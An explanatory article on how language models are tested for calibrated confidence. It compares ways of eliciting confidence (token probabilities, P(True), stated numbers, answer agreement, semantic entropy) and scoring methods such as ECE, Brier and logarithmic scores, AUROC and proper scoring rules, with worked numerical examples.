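# How language models are tested for calibrated confidence and reasoning under uncertainty

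## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. If a model gives a thousand answers with 70% confidence each, about 700 of them should be correct. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much, provided its confidence is low, and knowing a lot doesn't guarantee good calibration. People and software act on a model's answers without being able to check most of them, so trustworthy confidence figures would let them choose which ones to check. Researchers measure calibration mainly through behavioural tests, which use a model's outputs and not its internal workings.

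### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a model might assign 80% to "Canberra" and 15% to "Sydney". The surrounding software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat this product as the natural counterpart of confidence in older classification systems.

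The probabilities a language model assigns to text are an imperfect measure of how likely its answer is to be right. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them, so neither figure is the chance that the answer is right. A common mistake can also be a likely continuation because many people have written it.

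In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers feed a model vast quantities of data to give it general knowledge. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions, please its users or solve tasks. Some post-training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes this as amplifying a capacity for step-by-step reasoning that pre-training already provides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes capability gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, rather than to larger models alone. Post-training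 matters for calibration because it changes the token probabilities, so an 80% from a finished chatbot no longer simply reflects patterns in the pre-training text.

### Two models that are each right 90% of the time

Accuracy does not tell a user which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, illustrate this with two models that are each right 90% of the time. The first model's errors look identical to its correct answers, while the second is less confident when it is wrong, which alerts the user to possible errors. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 questions per model. Models A and B correspond to the paper's two models, and model C is an addition.

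| Model | Confidence in its answers | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| B | 100% on 80, 50% on 20 | 80 of 80, 10 of 20 | 90% |
| C | 100% on 80, 90% on 20 | 80 of 80, 10 of 20 | 98% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for finding the ten errors. Model B is perfectly calibrated too, but all its errors sit among the 20 answers with 50% confidence. What B has and A lacks is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Model C discriminates exactly as well as B, since its errors also fall in the lower group. But it is overconfident: its average confidence is eight percentage points above its accuracy. (Underconfidence is the reverse.)

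Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the difference between their two models to calibration. This is a bit loose, since they also note that a model with constant 70% confidence and 70% accuracy is perfectly calibrated. The distinction matters in practice. Someone who knows model C's record can learn to read its 90% as 50%, which makes C as useful as B. Relabelling can't improve A in this way, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

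Average overconfidence can also mislead. A model that is ten points overconfident on half its answers and ten points underconfident on the other half has an average overconfidence of zero.

### Why one answer proves almost nothing

One wrong answer given with 70% confidence is not evidence that a model is poorly calibrated, since 70% confidence allows for three failures in ten. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human judgment, makes the same point about a single false statement, but adds that if a judge assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judge. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence is a near-exception to this rule, because certainty allows for no failures.

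Calibration is measured over a set of answers, and a model can be calibrated on one set but not on another. For example, the answers a model gives with 70% confidence might be right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on history and 50% on chemistry. A user who relied on the overall figure would trust the chemistry answers too much.

The choice of questions can also distort the result. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against experiments that give many people only a handful of items, because a few deceptive items can make good calibration impossible. For example, when asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, many people answer wrongly and with some confidence. Adding more questions helps, but adding more people does not, and neither does running more models on the same short list.

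### Missing knowledge and open questions

Confidence applies to a single answer, while uncertainty, as researchers tend to use the word, describes how belief is spread over all possible answers. Suppose two models each put 40% on the same answer, but the first puts the remaining 60% on one other answer and the second spreads it over thirty. Both models have the same confidence in the shared answer, but the first is less uncertain.

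Uncertainty has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a half-remembered date, and more information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or ambiguity in the question. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard example of randomness, a fair coin, which no extra context or training data lets a model predict with better than 50% confidence. As an example of ambiguity, Liu and colleagues cite the question "What is the capital of this country?", which more knowledge of geography would not help a model answer. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model can also know the answer and still vary its replies between runs, because the question is ambiguous or the answer can be correctly phrased in several ways.

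Standard scores do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty because they use only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. They treat 50% confidence about a coin toss, which is aleatoric, the same as 50% confidence about a half-remembered date, which is epistemic. Yet the two call for different responses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and looking things up or training further when it is epistemic.

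A few tests avoid the problem by using questions whose true odds are known. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built one called LifeEval in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, so a well-calibrated model has to be unsure. The study tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The six ordinary chat models succeeded 52.8% of the time, close to that limit, but their average confidence was 66.5%, so their main weakness was underestimating the uncertainty in the life tables. The five reasoning models succeeded 54.2% of the time with 53.5% confidence.

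Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other even in toy cases. For example, a learner may know only that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. One school calls this maximal epistemic uncertainty because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely, while another calls it close to minimal because only two hypotheses remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which methods meant to estimate the two kinds separately ranked cases almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

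Their most relevant objection for chatbots is that conversation can resolve ambiguity. The uncertainty in the question about "this country" is irreducible only if the model has to answer at once, because otherwise it can ask which country the user means. This is a reason against having models abstain on every ambiguous question. It also means that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends partly on what a test allows the model to do.

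### The abilities that the tests cover

Matching confidence to correctness is the central ability, but good handling of uncertainty involves more than that, and researchers test several related abilities:

- Matching confidence to correctness, on questions with known answers.
- Declining to answer when the model does not know or the question has no answer. A model can fail in both directions, by guessing when it should stop or by withholding an answer it could have given.
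- Wording doubt faithfully. Most users never see a probability. They see "probably" or "I'm not certain", and those words should appear when the doubt is real.
- Forecasting events that have not happened yet, where the model cannot have met the answer in its training data.
- Keeping probabilities coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability. If rain tomorrow has a 70% chance, no rain must have 30%.
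- Revising probabilities when evidence arrives, for which Bayes' rule gives the correct amount, and then acting on them sensibly, for instance by refusing a bad bet.

A forecaster's probabilities can be coherent, meaning they obey the axioms of probability, without being calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues, following earlier work by Winkler and Murphy, distinguish obeying these axioms from knowing the subject. A forecaster who gives 70% to rain and 30% to no rain every day in a desert is coherent but badly calibrated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another gap, in language models that have been told a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models state this probability correctly when asked, but when they have to produce tosses of the coin, the probabilities they sample from do not match it.

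Hu and colleagues count this mismatch as a form of miscalibration, along with needless refusals, failures to use a tool when one is needed, and stories that all come out alike. In each case, the distribution a model produces differs from the one it ought to match. This is a reasonable way to connect these problems, but it uses the word very broadly. Most calibration scores measure only how closely confidence matches accuracy.

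### Where the tests come from

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that every weather forecast carry a number showing how confident the forecaster was in it. Lichtenstein and colleagues report Cooke's results for 1,951 predictions. Those marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those marked as having normal probability 93.8%, and those marked "doubtful" 78.7%. Cooke's marks separated more reliable predictions from less reliable ones, but they were not probabilities, so nobody could say whether they were calibrated.

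By 1950, forecasters who knew how their work would be scored could hedge by predicting something other than what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score, based on squared differences between forecast and outcome, that rewards forecasters for giving the probabilities they believe. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts in a period when it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell the days apart would do best by giving 30% every time, for a score of 0.42, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier added the errors for rain and for no rain, so these figures are twice those from the version common today.) Brier also saw that calibration was not enough, because the most useful forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

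Weather forecasters became very well calibrated. In US Weather Bureau data from 1967 and 1968, the chance of rain they gave for the period just ahead differed from the observed frequency by only three percentage points on average.

Most other people did much worse. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks that psychologists had tried. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* reports that on moderately difficult questions, people are typically right about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% confident. People did even worse when giving ranges for unknown quantities. Ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

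People who are overconfident in general can be underconfident on easy questions, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, students and clinical psychologists looked at hospital patients' personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was a psychiatric or a medical case. They were overconfident overall, but on the easy profiles they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%.

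Language models are neural networks, which a 2005 study found to be generally well calibrated on two-way classification. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) later compared a five-layer design from 1998 with a 110-layer design from 2016 on the same set of images. The small network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident in them, and that this confidence carries over to new images, where it isn't justified. They don't claim to have proved that this is the cause.

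The finding has not held for every later network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were only slightly overconfident on familiar kinds of data and more overconfident on unfamiliar kinds. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer networks were consistently underconfident on familiar data. Overconfidence seems to come from particular designs and training methods rather than being inherent to neural networks.

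Michael and colleagues combine the psychological and technical lines of research in their study of language models. Across six sets of questions, the eleven models had an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models also showed the hard-easy effect, with overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. On LifeEval, when a guess had to be within one year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

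Michael and colleagues favour the simplest explanation for the parallel with people, a statistical one in which confidence is a noisy signal that changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. That alone produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, so the models need not share any human motive, such as vanity. The nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy therefore partly reflects how hard the questions were.

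## How do testers obtain a model's confidence?

To compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, testers need a confidence score for each answer. They have four main ways to get one, and each can give a different score for the same answer.

| Signal | How the tester gets it | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Read the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Token probabilities | None |
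| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Verbalised confidence | Ask the model to state a number | Text only | A few tokens |
| Answer agreement | Ask the question repeatedly and count matching answers | Text only | Several more full answers |

The running example is the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a model correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson". The probabilities in this example are invented.

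### Token confidence

If the model gave "Thomas" a probability of 60% and then gave "Jefferson" 95%, its token confidence in "Thomas Jefferson" is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. Other wordings of the same answer, such as "Jefferson" alone, take up part of the remaining 43%. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that a tester can sometimes add up the probabilities of all the wordings, but that a complex claim has far too many.

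Token confidence can also be high for a false statement. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

Multiplying token probabilities also makes long answers look doubtful. If a reply has 30 tokens and the model gave each of them 97%, the product is only 40%. Many testers therefore take the geometric mean, which here is 97%. This corrects for length, but the result is an average confidence per token, not the probability that the answer is right.

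Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this. The tester labels the possible answers with letters and reads the probability the model gives to the letter it picks, since a letter is a single token with no synonyms. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of questions in this format. But its calibration got much worse when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely. A model that is good at comparing the listed answers can still be bad at judging whether any of them is right.

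### Asking the model whether its answer is true

A more direct approach is to show the model the question and its own answer, then ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives "A" is its confidence, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). If the model puts 80% on "A", its confidence in Jefferson is 80%. The wording of the answer should matter much less with this method, because the model is judging whether the claim is true.

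Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Almost all their experiments used models without post-training. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming, and guessing the last word of a passage. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

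Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. For example, when the question was who the third US president was, the model saw a list with Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, and had to say whether Monroe was right. This improved its judgments of short answers more than its judgments of programs and worked maths solutions.

Models were less accurate at judging their own answers than at judging answers written by people. This makes sense, since a model's wrong answers are ones that it assigned enough probability to produce.

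Kadavath and colleagues also tried to get a confidence figure before the model answered. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and trained it to predict the share that were right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know".

On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the chance that a random success gets higher confidence than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the last-word task, which the training had not covered, the AUROC was only 0.606. The Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always giving 50% confidence. When the training also included that task and two others, the AUROC rose to 0.853 and the Brier score fell to 0.108. P(IK) transferred well to arithmetic,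 at least in AUROC (0.928), but it seems unsafe to rely on it for kinds of questions not covered in training.

P(IK) has two other limits. It requires training the model, which most outside testers can't do. It also measures success, which doesn't always require knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can be right about three-quarters of the time by picking numbers at random.

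### Asking for a number

The tester can ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, and the model might reply "Thomas Jefferson, 95%". A large part of this method's appeal is that it works on any chatbot. But the model generates the number as text, so it may not match the token probabilities or how often the model would give the same answer if asked again. The model may only be imitating how people talk about confidence.

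To rule out imitation, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, to state its confidence on 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, where its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of people. The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's answer and a confidence label equal to the model's accuracy on that type of problem. The labels were crude, since an easy problem got a low label if it belonged to a hard type, but GPT-3 still learned the skill from them.

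They then tested the model on other kinds of problem, using the Brier score, where lower is better. One test set had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, so the token probability was split between them. Stated confidence did best there, scoring 0.220, against 0.337 for a trained version of P(True) and 0.374 for token confidence. The order reversed on multiplication and division problems with a single right answer: token confidence scored 0.104, P(True) 0.117 and stated confidence 0.155. On those problems, stated confidence did no better than giving the same confidence every time, which would have scored 0.153.

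Commercial chatbots can state their confidence without special training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. One of their measures was expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. On trivia, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for what they call the model's conditional probabilities.

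Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, often improved calibration further. On the science questions, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.056 with four. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

Many of the companies didn't provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. The study therefore compared stated numbers with answer agreement, and it doesn't show that stated numbers are better than actual token probabilities. The advantage of stated numbers on trivia was only in calibration. For GPT-4, the two signals were about equally good at identifying which answers to trust.

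Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results from five models on eight sets of questions, most of which required reasoning. The models nearly always stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUROC was only 0.627. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was a "cautious GPT" or a "confident GPT" made little difference.

Their most striking case is GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Working step by step, it was right 93.6% of the time and gave 100% confidence to every answer. Its ECE of 0.064 looks good, but the confidence scores were useless for finding the errors because they were all the same.

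### Asking the same question again

A model can answer the same question differently each time because the software picks tokens at random. If eight out of ten replies name Jefferson, the model's answer agreement for Jefferson is 80%. Testers expect a model's answers to vary less when it has learned the answer than when it is guessing.

On GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, barely better than chance, while agreement among five answers had an AUROC of 0.927. On professional law questions, the gain was much smaller, from 0.522 to 0.656. This is probably because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers rarely match, whereas a multiple-choice law question has only a few wrong options and the model can pick the same one repeatedly.

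Matching answers are easy to count when they are numbers or letters. With free text, the tester has to decide which replies count as the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group replies by meaning. Two replies go into the same group if each entails the other. For example, if "It was Jefferson" is true, then "The third president was Thomas Jefferson" is true, and vice versa. A language model or a specialised program judges whether one reply entails another.

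The method then measures how spread out the replies are over the groups, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. Suppose ten replies are all worded differently, and eight name Jefferson while two name Monroe. If the tester compares the exact text, there are ten different answers and the entropy is 3.32 bits, the highest possible value for ten replies. After grouping by meaning, there are only two answers and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If all ten replies named Jefferson, the entropy after grouping would be zero. This simpler version of the method needs only the text of the replies. The standard version also uses their token probabilities and performs about equally well.

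Semantic entropy describes a model's uncertainty about a question, not the probability that a particular answer is right, so testers can measure its discrimination but not directly its calibration. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on six models and five sets of questions, with ten replies per question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping replies by meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

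The method can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these replies in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Longer texts are even harder to group, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into individual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether the model answered those questions consistently.

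The more serious limitation of every form of answer agreement is that a model may repeat a common misconception in all ten replies, producing perfect agreement on a wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from run to run. Their example is a model that names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

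### Which signal works best?

Two recent comparisons seem to disagree. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) favour verbal hedges such as "probably", while in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) favour agreement between a model's answers.

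Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They asked each model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge if it was unsure. They then removed the stated number and had another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how confident the rest of the reply sounded. On average, these hedging scores did better than both the stated numbers and token confidence, by roughly 10% in both ECE and AUROC.

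There are reasons to be cautious about this result:

- Weak models flatter the hedging scores. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge tended to give such replies low confidence. The replies were often wrong as well, so the scores looked informative even though the model hadn't expressed any doubt.
- The lead is not consistent among strong models. For Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's reasoning model, stated numbers had a slightly higher AUROC than hedging. For GPT-4.1, token confidence had by far the lowest ECE, at 0.074 against 0.166 for hedging.
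- The judge saw the question and the explanation. It had instructions to score only how certain the reply sounded, but its own view of whether the answer was right may have leaked into the score.
- Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of replies on average, because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them.

Most importantly, the main comparison left out answer agreement because of its cost. Tao and colleagues did test it separately on the Qwen3 family of models, with ten extra replies per question. These are the results for the smallest and largest of the standard models in that test, with 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters:

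| Signal | ECE, 0.6B | ECE, 32B | AUROC, 0.6B | AUROC, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.579 | 0.149 | 0.570 | 0.688 |
| Stated number | 0.663 | 0.228 | 0.526 | 0.689 |
| Hedging | 0.356 | 0.218 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Answer agreement | 0.334 | 0.082 | 0.628 | 0.817 |

Answer agreement had the lowest ECE at both model sizes. Hedging had a higher AUROC than agreement for the small model, probably for the reason given above, but agreement had a clearly higher AUROC for the large model.

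Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long replies to science and mathematics questions, ten per prompt, from 12 post-trained models, including reasoning models. They compared agreement among the answers with stated confidence numbers, P(True) (the probability a model assigns to its answer being true) and a score built from token probabilities. They did not include hedging in the comparison. Only answer agreement tracked accuracy well. Stated numbers clustered at a few high values and had no meaningful relationship with accuracy in ordinary chat models, though they were somewhat better in some reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss. In several models, P(True) was close to 100% almost regardless of whether the answer was right. The token-based score failed because it multiplied so many probabilities. If every token in a 1,000-token reply has a probability of 99%, the score is about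 0.004%.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because hedging and answer agreement each performed best in a comparison that left out the other. In the only comparison that included both, answer agreement did better on all but the smallest models.

The "long answers" in the study by Müller and colleagues also suited answer agreement because they were worked solutions ending in a number or a true-or-false verdict, so it was usually easy to tell whether two matched. The researchers acknowledge that the method is much harder to apply to open-ended questions. They left out semantic entropy partly because splitting long scientific answers into claims would have taken too many resources.

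The conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found that stated numbers beat answer agreement, is harder to explain. The choice of measure explains part of it, since on trivia the stated numbers were better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The type of question seems to matter more. Stated numbers had their largest advantage on the misconception questions, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.445 for agreement, 0.350 for a single stated number, and 0.198 for stated numbers with four guesses. They were also a better guide to which of those answers to trust. A model is likely to repeat the same mistake on such questions, whereas in maths and science problems more of the errors are slips that change from one attempt to the next, which agreement can catch.

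Testers can also combine signals. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 give several ranked guesses in each of five replies, then calculated the probabilities that best fit the rankings. Compared with simple agreement, this brought confidence closer to actual accuracy, cutting the average ECE from 0.120 to 0.069. AUROC rose only from 0.669 to 0.676, so the scores were not much better at identifying wrong answers.

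Answer agreement therefore has the best evidence behind it for problems with short, checkable final answers, if the tester has enough compute for the extra runs. It is a poor choice for finding widely shared misconceptions, where a stated confidence score takes less compute and may well be more informative.

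## How are confidence and correctness turned into a score?

Testers can use several methods to combine a model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer was right to produce a score. Different methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

In the formulas below, N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i on a scale from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The example throughout this section is invented and has two models, each answering ten questions. The first gives 90% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 60% to the other five, of which two are right. Its accuracy is 60% and its average confidence is 75%. The second also gets six right, but gives 60% confidence to every answer.

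### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The tester groups answers with similar confidence into bins and draws a point for each bin's average confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example model has two points below the diagonal, one with 80% accuracy at 90% confidence and the other with 40% accuracy at 60% confidence. The rival's only point is on the diagonal.

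*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces reliability diagrams back to tables that meteorologists made around 1920. A point based on three answers looks the same as one based on three thousand, so it helps to show how many answers are at each confidence level. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does this with separate histograms of right and wrong answers under the curve.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

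ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is their accuracy and conf_b is their average confidence. For the example model, half the answers have a gap of 0.1 and half have a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The rival's ECE is 0. A low ECE means that users can read a model's confidence as roughly how often it is right.

A variant squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root:

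RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

For the example model this is √0.025, or about 0.158. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, and Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer it in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* because they expect extreme miscalibration to do the most harm. Papers often use "calibration error" for either version, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

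Neither version shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Testers can check this by subtracting accuracy from average confidence, which gives +0.15 for the example model. That difference equals the ECE only because the model is overconfident in both groups.

### Scores that reward honest confidence

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each confidence figure with the result for that answer:

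Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Under the Brier score, the penalty at 90% confidence is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60% confidence, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The example model's penalties total 2.25 over ten questions, which average to a score of 0.225. The rival scores 0.24. Lower is better, so the example model beats the rival on the Brier score, although the rival does better on ECE.

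The logarithmic score uses the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, which is pᵢ for a right answer and 1 − pᵢ for a wrong one:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

In this form lower is again better, and the example model scores 0.65 against the rival's 0.67. The logarithmic score penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model raises its confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99.9%, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to nearly 1, while the logarithmic penalty triples from 2.3 to 6.9 and becomes infinite at 100%. GPT-4 gave all its answers to the GSM8K maths problems with 100% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.064 and an infinite logarithmic score. Testers can avoid infinite scores by capping confidence just below 100%, but then the result depends heavily on the cap.

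Both scores are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if honesty is the only best choice. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability p of being right, but reports q. The expected cost is:

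p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty.

Absolute error, the average of |pᵢ − yᵢ|, looks just as reasonable but fails this test. Its expected cost is:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This is a straight line in q. If p is above one half, the line slopes down all the way to q = 1, so the best report is 100%. A forecaster who believes 80% expects a cost of 0.32 from saying so and only 0.20 from claiming certainty. The same thing happens with the ten questions:

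| Confidence in the two groups | Absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.39 | 0.225 |
| 80% and 40%, the actual success rates | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Exaggerating the model's confidence lowers its absolute error, while correcting that confidence raises the error. Gneiting and Raftery give a similar warning about the linear score, which is the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Plain accuracy, which counts a yes-or-no forecast as right if its probability is on the correct side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper. Reporting an honest probability never lowers the expected score, but forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same.

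Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, describe a proper score as the loss from decisions made by trusting the probabilities. Suppose a user relies on an answer only if the confidence p is above a threshold t. The loss is t for relying on a wrong answer and 1 − t for ignoring a right one, which makes t the sensible threshold for this user. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss is (1 − p)²/2 for a right answer and p²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the Brier score. So the Brier score measures how useful the confidence figures are to users whose thresholds are spread evenly over that range. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the logarithmic score corresponds to weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), which gives much more weight to users with thresholds near 0 or 1.

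An average over users can hide differences between them. For a user with a threshold of 70%, the example model costs 0.13 per question and the rival 0.18. With a threshold of 85%, the order reverses, at 0.115 for the example model and 0.09 for the rival, because this user relies on answers marked 90% that are right only 80% of the time. If testers know which threshold matters, they should calculate the cost at that threshold. (Some tests of abstention fix a threshold by subtracting marks for wrong answers.)

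### Separating right answers from wrong ones

AUROC uses only the order of the confidence figures. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example model's six right answers and four wrong ones form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the two are tied in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. All of the rival's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

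Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's formula leaves out the half credit for ties and counts only pairs where the right answer has strictly higher confidence. Taken literally, it would give the example model 0.5 and the rival 0. The omission makes little difference for token confidence, which rarely produces exact ties, but a lot for chatbots that repeatedly state the same few numbers.

AUROC stays the same if the example model reports confidences of 80% and 40%, or 9% and 6%, instead of 90% and 60%. It therefore measures discrimination alone, and a user can't work out from a high AUROC which confidence threshold is safe.

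A curve of accuracy against coverage shows what discrimination is worth in practice. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers if it declines whenever its confidence is below a threshold τ:

Coverage(τ) = (number of answers with pᵢ ≥ τ) / N

Accuracy(τ) = (number of right answers with pᵢ ≥ τ) / (number of answers with pᵢ ≥ τ)

The example model is 60% accurate when it answers every question and 80% accurate when it answers only the half it is most confident about. The rival model can't improve its accuracy by answering fewer questions, because every confidence threshold keeps either all its answers or none.

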